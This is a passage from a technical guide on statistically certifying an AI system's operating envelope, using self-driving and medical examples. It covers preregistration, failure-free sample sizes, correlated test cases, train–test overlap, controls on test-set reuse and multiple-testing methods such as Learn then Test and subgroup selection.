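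The entry on failure addresses the strong temptation to narrow the envelope after a failed test and reuse the results. Suppose a test of 1,000 drives produces 15 failures, eight of them on rural roads on rainy days. The developer could drop that condition and report seven failures in about 900 drives, which looks excellent. Dropping the condition may well be right, but the 1,000 drives have then been used to choose the smaller envelope, so it needs a new test.

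The log of earlier boundaries must also include failed tests. At an error level of 5%, about one in 20 envelopes with a true failure rate just above the limit will pass, and readers need to know about the 19 that failed.

### How AI evaluators register their tests

Preregistration is still unusual in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require it. NeurIPS workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021 attracted few submissions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) lists PREP-eval, a protocol written specifically for AI evaluations, as "forthcoming" in its references.

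*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard that lists what AI developers should disclose when they test models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. One criterion requires the report to state which results could have "falsified" its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's sample answer, a fictional developer has told the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise its model's risk level if at least three of five listed results occur. One of the five is a score above the human expert average on two or more benchmark tests.

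This would suit an operating envelope well, since "13 or more failures in 1,000 drives" is such a statement. The basic requirement is weak, though, because a developer can meet it by thinking up a falsifying result after the test. The standard also grades the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a report could get full marks for clearly describing a poor test.

Two studies by the same researcher provide a rare chance to compare registered plans with what happened. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested whether six language models leave out important medical advice, and whether they leave out more when a patient asks than when a doctor does. A table in the paper sets each registered analysis beside the one actually carried out, and some of the differences matter:

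- The plan excluded data from pilot runs, but 540 of the 785 scores in the main analysis came from one.
- The plan included a check of the AI scorer against physicians, which did not take place.
- The published analysis found that all six models left out more than a set level of advice. Under the registered analysis, five of the six did.

The pilot data are the most serious of these for anyone validating an envelope. Pilot results helped choose the medical scenarios, since a scenario had to trigger cautious behaviour in at least four models to qualify. Pilot scores may therefore partly reflect this selection, and can make the problem look more common than it would in new scenarios.

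*IatroBench* also shows that an exclusion rule can reverse a result. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned a blank answer, mostly when the question came from a doctor. If blanks get the worst possible score, the model appears to leave out more when a doctor asks, but if they are dropped, as the registration required, it appears to leave out more when a patient asks. For a safety claim, it usually makes sense to count a blank as a failure, because the user got no help. But a developer who chooses the rule after seeing the results could choose either conclusion.

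The registration for the scaffolding study had different problems. The registered questions on sycophancy actually tested factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them through an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison. The plan had not specified whether the main analysis would use short prompts, long prompts or both, and the analysis used only short ones. A second registered experiment was supposed to use new questions, but all 600 had already appeared in the main study, so its results are purely descriptive.

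Readers can judge each of these departures because the plans were registered and Gringras listed them. Registration did not prevent any of the departures, but without it, nobody outside the studies would have known that the pilot scores were meant to be excluded or that the second experiment was meant to use new questions.

To compare a test with its plan, readers also need to know how the evaluators ran the test. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into standard records. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result, so there was usually no second result to compare. The framework includes preregistration of the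 evaluation's design, but the cards leave commitments made before a test to separate registries, so a developer would need to link each card to its registry entry.

### Does registration change results?

The best-known evidence comes from heart medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register trials on a public website, only two (8%) did.

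A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, and registration is a plausible cause. A researcher who has named the main outcome in advance cannot swap it for another that happened to improve. But other things also changed between the two periods. Ordinary treatment for heart disease got better, for example, which left new drugs less room to improve on it. We therefore cannot tell from the count how much of the fall came from registration.

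Replication projects provide similar evidence, with similar limits. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project that repeated 100 psychology studies using the original materials and large samples. Only 36% of the repeats found a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects were on average about half as large as the originals. One would expect this if the original researchers had often reported the most favourable of several analyses, but journals' preference for positive results could also produce it.

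There seems to be no comparable study of AI evaluations with and without registration, but the scaffolding study gives an idea of how much freedom an evaluator has if nothing is fixed. In its main analysis, a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer made the models 0.8 percentage points less safe. Gringras then repeated the analysis in 384 ways, varying nine choices such as how to score the answers. In 74% of these analyses, the same scaffold made the models significantly safer, so an evaluator who wanted either result could have reached it through defensible choices.

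Registering a test does not make it a good test. Gringras registered the sycophancy questions carefully, and they still measured the wrong thing. A developer can likewise register a limit that is too lax, or a sampling plan that misses the most dangerous roads, and then follow it faithfully.

### Private looks, vague plans and other objections

A developer could run the test in private, register the envelope after seeing it pass, and then present the results as confirmation. The registration date proves only when someone deposited the document. The best protection is to test on data generated after that date, such as later drives or new patients, with timestamps that an outsider can check. Such protection is harder to get with a fixed set of benchmark questions, which the developer may already have tried, so somebody else has to control access to them.

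Even with new data, a developer can register five rival envelopes and publish only the one that passes. A public registry makes this easier to spot, especially if it keeps abandoned registrations visible. If registration is private, the third party that receives the plans has to report how many there were.

Vagueness is probably a more common problem than cheating. A plan to test "in adverse weather" with "appropriate exclusions" leaves nearly every important decision open. The developer can check for this by giving the plan and some made-up results to two people who have not discussed it. If they disagree about whether the envelope passed, the plan needs more detail. Better still, the developer can deposit the code that will turn raw results into a pass or fail.

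Developers who object that publishing a plan gives away the test can usually publish the boundary, the limit and the pass mark while keeping the test cases secret. Secrecy may be needed because a company could train its system on published cases, and because questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves. For the secret parts, McCaslin and colleagues allow the developer to share its plan with a credible third party. A developer can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The code does not reveal the file, but if the developer releases the file later, anyone can use the code to confirm that the file has not been altered.

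The remaining objection, that a fixed plan restricts engineers too much, has some merit. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful but still recommended it. The delay will affect companies that update their software every few weeks more than it affects most academics.

A registration can still allow changes. McCaslin and colleagues let developers revise an interpretation when new facts emerge, provided that they disclose the revision. Replacing the faulty sycophancy questions was a good use of that freedom, because following the original plan would have precisely measured the wrong thing. Engineers can also explore the confirmation data freely after the registered analysis, as long as they label what they find as exploratory and test it again before relying on it.

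A developer should never have to delay a safety decision to follow the plan. If the cars in the running example start hitting a new type of road barrier on drive 300, the developer should take them off the road that day. The registration above allows this, but the developer would then need a new registration and 1,000 new drives to certify the envelope.

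## Testing a fixed envelope on data that played no part in choosing it

After registering the boundary and the pass mark, the developer draws cases at random from expected use inside the envelope and runs the system on them. Reviewers who do not know which condition a case came from score the results, and a statistician checks that the upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than the limit. Nobody may change the software, its settings or the sensors during the test, because the registration covers only one version.

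### Drawing and scoring the cases

To support a claim about average performance, test cases should occur in the same proportions as in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%.

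The testers could correct their figures by weighting the results to match the real mix of cases, but some cases would then count for much more than others. Suppose customers take 30% of their trips on freeways, but only 50 of 1,000 test drives were on freeways. Each freeway failure then adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimated failure rate, while a failure elsewhere adds only 0.07. The estimate depends heavily on those 50 drives, and the testers have to allow for that when they calculate the upper bound.

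Developers sometimes add extra hard cases to a test set. The FDA accepts this in its guidance on computer-assisted detection software, which marks possible disease on medical scans. A developer might add scans with small polyps, for example, as long as they fall within the intended use. The agency suggests also reporting results for consecutive patients from each hospital, who better represent ordinary practice. It does not accept test cases chosen because of how the device performed on them.

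Under the guidance, developers should also fix the scoring rule before the evaluation. For example, a mark on a scan could count as correct if its centre falls inside the diseased area, or only if it overlaps that area by some minimum amount.

### How many cases the test needs

The simplest test allows no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a system gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. To keep the risk of a wrong certificate at or below the error level α, the developer sets *p* to the limit and chooses *n* so that

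(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, or *n* ≥ ln α ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For a limit of 2% and an error level of 5%, this gives 148.3, so the developer needs 149 cases without a failure. A system with a failure rate above 2% is even less likely to pass than one at exactly 2%. When the limit is small and the error level is 5%, *n* is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit of one failure in 10,000 requires about 30,000 cases without a failure.

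This test needs few cases, but many good systems fail it. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the maximum allowed, has only a 47% chance of completing 149 cases without a failure. A larger test can allow a few failures at the same error level. The upper bound is then the true failure rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time.

| Failures allowed | Cases tested | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
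|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% | 46% |
| 4 | 456 | 92% | 52% |
| 12 | 1,000 | over 99% | 79% |

The last row is the plan registered for the running example. If the developer expects a true rate of about 0.5%, 386 or 456 cases would be enough.

Wiesbrock gives an approximate formula for planning such a test. If *p*₀ is the limit and *p* is the rate the developer expects,

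*n* ≥ (*a*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *b*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*)².

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution. They are 0.84 and 1.64 if the developer accepts a 20% chance of failing a good system and a 5% chance of certifying a bad one. The formula gives about 990 cases for an expected rate of 1%. It gives about 4,400 for a rate of 1.5%, because a system just under the limit is hard to distinguish from one just over it.

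The developer has to choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose a developer plans 149 cases, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 236 cases because a test of that size can be passed with one failure. A system with a 2% failure rate would pass under this procedure about 7.5% of the time, so developers who check results repeatedly as data accumulate need methods designed for that.

### Cases that fail together

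All these sample sizes assume independent cases. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes an aircraft warning system that looks for "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis. The system examines 12 successive camera images and confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least six. The model may miss the sign in up to 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the system would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000, well within its allowance of one in 5,000.

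But successive images show the same sign in the same light, so glare that hides it in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the model misses a sign in all 12 images or in none, and the system misses one sign in ten. Pai uses the independence assumption to set a requirement for the model, but warns that engineers cannot use it to verify that the model meets the requirement.

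The same problem could undermine the test in the running example. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 video clips, ten from each of 100 drives, and still allows 12 failures. If the true failure rate is 2%, and the system fails on either all of a drive's clips or none of them, it will pass if at most one drive has failures. The chance of passing is then about 40%, compared with 4% if the clips were independent.

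Most data lie between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of cases is *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total number of cases, *m* is the number in each cluster, and *r* is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. If *r* is 0.3, the 1,000 clips carry about as much information as 270 independent ones.

The registered plan mostly avoids this problem by counting whole drives, but drives can also be related. If 200 rainy drives all took place during two storms, they are weak evidence about rain in general, so the developer should spread the drives over many days, cars and roads.

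Researchers can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), a study of driving software, drew new sets of drives from the original ones 2,000 times and measured how much the results varied. This does not work if the system never failed, because every new set also contains zero failures and the upper bound comes out as zero. The developer then has to use the zero-failure formula, with *n* as the number of independent drives.

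### Test data that resemble the training data

Even when test cases are independent of one another, they can be too similar to the data the developer used to train the system or draw the boundary. In NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, driving software plans a path through recorded scenes from four cities. Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of its test scenes were within four metres of a training scene.

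To measure the effect, they divided the cities into separate training and test regions. They trained each model once on the original training set and once on a new one limited to the training regions, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither set. The original set often included other drives through the same places. The three models that used cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, on a 100-point scale, when their training data excluded those places. A simple model without sensors, which could not identify places, scored only 1.5 points lower.

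Most of the loss came from scenes in which the software failed completely. The share of scenes with a score of zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6% for the DiffusionDrive model and from 2.7% to 5.5% for DrivoR. A developer who relied on the original split could have underestimated the rate of complete failures in new places by about half.

Most of the difference comes from familiar places. Training on the original set gave DiffusionDrive an advantage of 6.9 points where a training drive had passed in the same direction, but 0.7 points elsewhere. Models trained on the original set also predicted roads that none of their cameras could see.

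Earlier researchers had concluded that such memorisation was unlikely, because leaving Pittsburgh out of the training data did not lower a model's score there on a benchmark that included artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes, two models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Poh and colleagues did not test whether memorisation also helps in re-rendered scenes, so the size of the effect may depend on the type of test.

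Keeping each recorded sequence in a single set does not prevent this overlap. Another driving dataset, nuScenes, is split this way, but *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found that about 80% of its validation samples and 85% of its test samples were within five metres of a training sample.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes perceptual hashing, which developers can use to search for near-duplicate images. A program computes a short code from each image, and similar images get similar codes. This can find two frames from the same drive, but it may miss the same junction photographed from another direction. For medical images, a better safeguard is to keep all scans from one patient in the same set.

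Data can also contain information that the system would not have had at the time. A map updated after the test drives might show roadworks that the car would have had to detect itself. A hospital record might list a drug that a doctor prescribed only after making the diagnosis that the software is supposed to predict. To avoid this, the developer has to reconstruct what information was available when the system would have acted.

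### When to test in a new place or period

Whether a developer can test in familiar places depends on where the envelope says the system will work. If a robotaxi will operate only on the mapped streets where it was trained, the developer should test it there, because any advantage from that training will also be present in service. The test drives should still take place on later days, because road layouts and traffic change. But if the envelope covers streets in any city, the developer needs to test in cities that supplied no data for training or for choosing the envelope.

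Where the new data come from matters especially for a post hoc envelope. Engineers may have excluded one awkward junction because a self-driving car kept failing there. That exclusion will also lower the failure rate on later drives in the same city, but another city will have its own awkward junctions that nobody has excluded yet.

A random split of existing data can be enough if the system will be used in the same places, with the same equipment and in similar circumstances. The developer must split the data before anyone sees the scores, and must keep all data from the same drive or patient on one side of the split. In the running example, the developer could have set aside half of the original 2,000 cases, or 50 per condition. The ten conditions in the envelope would have had a total of 500 confirmation cases, enough to allow four failures.

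That would have saved the cost of new drives, but a system with a 1% failure rate would have had only a 44% chance of passing. The developer would also have had only 50 cases per condition to draw the boundary, so more bad conditions would have got into the envelope by luck.

For a claim about new sites, the number of sites matters as well as the number of cases. A thousand drives in one new city provide good evidence about that city but little about how much cities differ. By the same formula as before, a developer would need to test 29 randomly chosen cities without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at most 10% of cities would fail the requirement. Most developers could not test in that many cities, but they can limit the envelope to the cities they have tested or give engineering reasons why other cities should be similar.

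### Repeated tries at the same case

Many AI systems can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Suppose one system always fails on the same 2% of cases, and another has a 2% chance of failing each time it tries a case. With one try per case, both have an expected failure rate of 2%. With four tries, the first still fails on 2% of cases, but the second fails at least once on about 8%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in language models in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants. These models could solve every group when given several chances, so they had the ability but did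 not use it reliably.

These figures do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately selected questions that models find difficult. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

For a claim about average performance, the best use of a limited budget is usually to test many different cases once each. But if a hospital will run the same check on a patient every hour, or a company needs the same answer every time, the developer should also repeat some cases and register how many of the tries must succeed. Repeated tries at the same case form a cluster, so four tries at each of 250 cases don't count as 1,000 separate cases.

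### Using the same test set again

New test data are expensive, so developers are tempted to reuse the same set for the next version or envelope. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates the danger with an invented example. A developer compares 50 candidate models on the same 200 test cases and picks the one with the highest accuracy, 92%. On 200 cases that played no part in the choice, the model's accuracy is 86%, which is roughly its true value. If all 50 models were equally good and their scores independent, luck alone would produce a gap of about this size.

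The FDA discourages repeated use of test data in its guidance on computer-assisted detection, but recognises that medical images are hard to collect. It recommends several controls for a developer who wants to reuse them:

- The developer draws each test set at random from a larger database that keeps growing, and retires images from outdated equipment.
- Each case has a small, fixed limit on how many times the developer can use it.
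- A "firewall" separates the team that runs the tests from everyone else, especially the engineers who develop the software. Only summary results may leave the testing team.
- An access log records who used the data, under what conditions and with what summary results.
- The developer reports results separately for reused cases and for cases that nobody has used before.

The log should also include tests whose results the developer never sent to the agency, so reviewers can see how often the developer has used the data. The guidance is not binding, and a company that makes claims about specific patient groups has further rules to consider.

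Comparing a system's results on new and reused cases can reveal whether developers have tuned it to the test set. Suppose the system fails in three of 500 reused cases and four of 100 new ones. If the true failure rate were the same in both groups, the new cases would account for at least four of the seven failures only about 2% of the time. A smaller gap would be hard to distinguish from chance because, as the FDA notes, the confidence intervals for these subsets will be wider.

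The firewall reduces how much developers learn about the test data, but even summary results help them choose what to try next. The FDA's controls do not include a calculation of how much error this could cause.

### Answering only yes or no

To address this problem, Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout in 2015. It adds random noise to test results to limit how much a developer can learn about the test set. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues note that such methods often need very large datasets or a lot of noise, and they develop an alternative for the smaller datasets common in medicine.

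In this method, the developer submits one update at a time and learns only whether it passed. The first update cannot depend on any answer. The second can depend on whether the first passed, so there are two possible second updates. There are four possible third updates, one for each sequence of two answers. Three rounds of testing therefore form a tree of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible tests, and *T* rounds form a tree of 2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 possible tests.

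The developer will carry out only three of the seven tests, and nobody has to write down the others. The answers are the only information the developer receives from the test data, so each sequence of answers leads to an update that does not otherwise depend on those data. An ordinary statistical test is therefore valid in each of the seven cases. If the testers divide a 5% error level equally among them, each test has an error level of about 0.7%, and the chance of approving even one unacceptable update stays at or below 5%.

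A developer could use the same method for successive envelopes, provided that the reusable test set played no part in drawing the first one. Four envelopes would give a tree of 15 possible tests, each with an error level of 0.33%, so an envelope would need 283 failure-free cases instead of 149. Each further revision roughly doubles the number of possible tests but adds only about 34 to the number of cases needed.

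Dividing the error level equally is safe, but it reserves most of it for tests that will never take place. Feng and colleagues recover some of it by recycling, which moves an update's share of the error level to later tests when the update passes. This does not weaken the guarantee. If the approved update was acceptable, the approval was not an error and used none of the error level. If it was unacceptable, the guarantee has already failed in this run, and further errors do not count again.

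They also account for the similarity between updates. Two versions of a model usually make many of the same mistakes on the same cases, so at least one of them is less likely to pass by chance than if the two models were unrelated. In their most powerful version, the developer describes in advance how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the test results. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the easier it is for good updates to pass.

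In one simulation, Feng and colleagues started with the best possible model, so every change was unacceptable. A simulated developer submitted 50 changes, saw only yes-or-no answers, and used them to try to exploit a test set of 100 cases. When each change only had to pass an ordinary test at the intended error level of 10%, the procedure approved at least one unacceptable change 75% of the time. All the methods that accounted for the tree kept that rate at 10% or below.

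A second simulation tested whether the methods would approve good updates. The developer submitted up to 15 updates, most of them improvements, to a test set of 800 cases. On average, dividing the error level equally led to two approvals, recycling led to 4.5, and the version with an advance plan led to 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on real intensive-care data, where the model predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

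*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to AI agents that repeatedly modify a system. The agent had 200 rounds and could propose up to eight changes per round. The number of possible histories before the last round has 190 digits, but most of them include many accepted changes. The method therefore divides the error level according to how many changes it has accepted so far, which leaves more for histories with few accepted changes, the ones likely to occur. On a standard classification task, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements, compared with none for this method. Its final systems performed almost as well as those from the best alternatives. However, later improvements have to be larger to be accepted.

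Yes-or-no answers have a serious drawback for safety work, because a developer who learns only that an envelope failed cannot tell whether to exclude rain or fix the brakes. If the testers see a dangerous fault, they should tell the engineers at once and stop using that test set to certify later envelopes.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a simple alternative in which the developer freezes each candidate, collects a fresh sample for it, and divides the error level among the candidates. Four envelopes would each need 217 failure-free cases, or 868 in total, compared with 283 if the cases were reused. But the engineers could study every earlier failure in detail. A company whose cars make thousands of trips a week should probably choose fresh data, while a hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease may have to reuse what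 it has.

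## Choosing and certifying an envelope from the same data

When new cases are too rare or expensive to collect, a developer may have to choose and certify an envelope from the same data. Even when a separate confirmation study is feasible, it usually gives only a yes or no for a single envelope. Müller, Reeve and colleagues (2023) note in *Isotonic subgroup selection* that if the answer is no, researchers cannot then use the study to identify a smaller envelope that works.

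Medical statisticians have long distrusted claims tested on the same data that suggested them. In *Optimal subgroup selection*, Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021) quote a widely cited warning that post hoc observations "should be treated with scepticism irrespective of their statistical significance", then show that such claims can be justified if the researcher sets up the search carefully. A developer choosing an envelope this way has to limit the search in advance and use a stricter test to account for the search.

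### A fixed list of candidates

In the running example, the 20 conditions came from the test plan, so the developer fixed the list before seeing any results. A test on the original data is therefore valid if it accounts for all 20 conditions.

The simplest way to do this is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error level by the number of candidates. With 20 conditions and an overall error level of 5%, each condition gets 0.25%. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. So if each bad condition has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%, even if their results are related.

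The original 100 cases per condition are too few for this. Even without a correction, a perfect score is not enough, because a condition with a true failure rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of showing no failures in 100 cases. With the correction, each condition needs 297 cases without a failure, or 5,940 cases in all. A condition with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass that test only about 23% of the time.

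The registered test of ten conditions described earlier needed no such correction to support a claim about every condition, because a single failure was enough to reject the whole envelope. Here the developer keeps whichever conditions pass, so each bad condition adds another chance of keeping one by mistake.

Holm's procedure is a slightly less strict version. It ranks the conditions by the strength of their evidence and tests the strongest at 5% ÷ 20. If that passes, it tests the next at 5% ÷ 19, and so on until one fails. The tenth condition would need 267 failure-free cases instead of 297.

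The candidates can also be whole envelopes, each with its own average claim. The table shows the cost of searching larger lists.

| Candidates | Number | Error level for each | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One registered envelope | 1 | 5% | 149 |
| The 20 conditions | 20 | 0.25% | 297 |
| All envelopes defined by five yes-or-no tags | 243 | 0.02% | 421 |
| All possible sets of the 20 conditions | 1,048,575 | 0.000005% | 835 |

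The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of candidate envelopes, so a developer can correct for a million envelopes with fewer than six times as many cases as for one. The ten conditions that the developer kept have 1,000 cases in total, more than the 835 in the last row. They could therefore support an average claim, but only if they had at most one failure, whereas the registered test on new data allowed 12. Ten conditions with a typical reported rate of 0.9% would not pass, because they would have about nine failures.

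Once several candidates have passed a corrected test, the developer can choose among them for any reason. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) applies this to software that decides which possible power-grid failures engineers can skip checking. It divides the error level among several audit sizes fixed in advance. The operator can then pick the size that requires the least work after seeing the audit results, because the guarantee covers all the sizes at once.

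### Setting a confidence threshold

In selective classification, a system declines cases when its confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among accepted cases, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases the system accepts.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm that picks the threshold from labelled data. It sorts the cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate among accepted cases is below the limit, it tries a lower threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases need 13 steps, and each bound uses one thirteenth of the error level.

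They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Without abstaining, their network was wrong on about 6.5% of the images. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence and used about 5,000 images to set the threshold. On about 5,000 other images, the system accepted 79% and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 2% error limit, it accepted 85% and got 1.5% of those wrong.

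However, the proof sketch assumes the 13 thresholds were fixed in advance. But each result determines which threshold is tested next, as in the tree of possible updates in the previous section, and the search could end at almost any of the 5,000 cases. A strict Bonferroni correction would therefore divide the error level by about 5,000. For a 2% limit and a 5% error level, the number of accepted cases needed, all without failures, would rise from 276 to 570. In practice, the original guarantee is probably close to correct, because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases.

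Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, avoid the problem and extend the idea to other settings. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Before looking at the labelled data, the developer lists the settings to consider, such as 1,001 evenly spaced thresholds.
2. For each setting, the developer calculates a p-value for the null hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit.
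3. A correction for multiple tests returns the settings that pass.
4. The developer picks any of them, including the one with the best coverage on the same data.

With 1,001 thresholds, a Bonferroni correction would test each one at only 1/1,001 of the error level. If the developer can say in advance which settings are likely to be safest, fixed-sequence testing is usually better. The developer tests the settings in that order, each at the full error level, and stops at the first one that fails.

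Suppose a developer wants to know how much fog a car can handle, with a failure limit of 2% and an error level of 5%. Before looking at the results, the developer decides to start with the clearest weather. Each envelope includes all the drives from the one above it.

| Minimum visibility | Drives | Failures allowed | Failures observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 metres | 500 | 4 | 3 | Certified |
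| 1,500 metres | 700 | 7 | 6 | Certified |
| 1,000 metres | 1,000 | 12 | 14 | Not certified; stop |
| 500 metres | 1,300 | – | – | Not tested |

The developer can certify the car down to 1,500 metres. No correction is needed because the procedure can make a mistake only by passing the first bad envelope in the sequence. It has at most a 5% chance of doing that, and otherwise it stops there. However, one unlucky result near the start ends the search, so Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points and divide the error level among them.

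A system may also have to meet several limits, such as one for collisions and another for unnecessary stops. The developer then calculates a p-value for each limit and gives each setting the largest of its p-values, so a setting passes only if the evidence is strong enough for every limit.

### Where these methods stand now

Researchers still use both methods. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the 2017 algorithm to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, which are instrument readings of the weights of a molecule's fragments. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a book-length treatment, extends Learn then Test to limits on the worst few per cent of outcomes, to several competing goals and to cases with few human labels. It also covers versions based on e-values, a running measure of evidence that remains valid however often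 someone checks it.

Much recent work concerns language models that should decline questions they are likely to get wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the error rate among the answers a model gives, and picks the loosest threshold whose bound meets the limit. A more accurate confidence score lets the model answer more questions, but does not by itself guarantee an error rate. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen from data as a separate statistical question. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) warns that people may mistake a target error rate for a guarantee when nobody has certified the threshold. It also finds that tighter bounds recover some of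 the coverage lost to certification. Claims about such thresholds normally hold on average rather than under every condition.

### Guarantees for every point in a region

A claim about every condition is harder to prove when the conditions vary continuously, as rainfall and visibility do. There may be only one test drive at exactly 3.2 millimetres of rain an hour and 840 metres of visibility. To say anything about the failure rate under those conditions, the developer must assume that it resembles the rate under similar ones.

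Reeve and colleagues study this problem as subgroup selection. They look for the largest region in which the expected outcome meets a threshold at every point, with a fixed limit on the chance of including any point that misses the threshold. They prove that the developer must know a limit on how fast the failure rate can change, not just assume that it changes gradually. Without that knowledge, any method that keeps the guarantee can do no better than one that ignores the data, because a narrow peak of failures could always lie between two test cases.

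Suppose engineers know that the failure rate changes by at most half a percentage point for every 100 metres of visibility, so it can vary by at most one percentage point within a band 200 metres wide. If the developer shows that the average rate in the band is at most 1%, the rate must be at most 2% everywhere in the band. Reeve and colleagues do something similar with many small cubes, which have one dimension for each measurement. They test each cube, combine the tests by Holm's procedure and choose the largest suitable region inside the cubes that pass.

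This approach needs a lot of data if there are many measurements. In a simple version of the mathematical model, halving the coverage lost to uncertainty takes roughly 32 times as many cases with two measurements and 256 times as many with five. The limit on how fast the rate changes also has to come from knowledge of the system. A camera that works well until the sun reaches a particular angle could easily exceed that limit.

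Müller and colleagues replace that limit with an assumption about the direction in which risk changes. For driving, the assumption might be that failures never become less common as rain gets heavier or visibility falls. Under that assumption, a car that is safe in five millimetres of rain an hour with 800 metres of visibility is also safe in any lighter rain with better visibility.

The test for each point uses only cases in equally hard or harder conditions, starting with the nearest. With a required success rate of 98%, each success adds 0.02 to a running total and each failure subtracts 0.98. If the car failed more than 2% of the time at that point, it would fail at least as often in the harder conditions, so the total should tend to fall. A large enough rise is therefore evidence that the point is safe. The procedure then corrects for testing many points and accepts each point that passes,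 along with all easier conditions.

In simulations with 14 patterns of outcomes, this method generally found more of the acceptable region than the alternatives did. *Nonparametric inference under shape constraints* (Samworth, 2025) presents it as a practical alternative to methods based on smoothness because users do not have to choose tuning settings. Samworth helped develop both approaches.

The assumption about direction is easier to explain to a reviewer than a numerical limit on change, but it can still be false. A car may do worse in light traffic than in heavy traffic because it drives faster, or worse on a clear evening than on a cloudy one because of glare. Developers should use the method only for measurements where engineers have good reason to expect harm to change in only one direction as the measurement increases.

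### Chiseling

Cheng, Spector and Janson (2025), in *Chiseling*, need neither assumption, but they prove only an average claim. Their method starts with the whole intended use and repeatedly cuts parts away, as a sculptor cuts stone. A program hides all the results at first and reveals them only for the parts that have been cut:

1. The engineers choose a part to remove, using prior knowledge and any results already revealed. They may use any machine-learning model to help.
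2. The program removes that part and reveals its results.
3. The engineers decide whether to test the remaining region and how much of the error level to spend. The program reports only whether the region passed.
4. If it passed, they stop and certify the region. If not, they go back to the first step, until they have nothing left to test.

Once a part of the envelope has been removed, nobody may put it back. For measurements such as visibility, the boundary moves inwards until it reaches the next test case. The program then reveals the result of that case, and the engineers can update their model before moving the boundary again.

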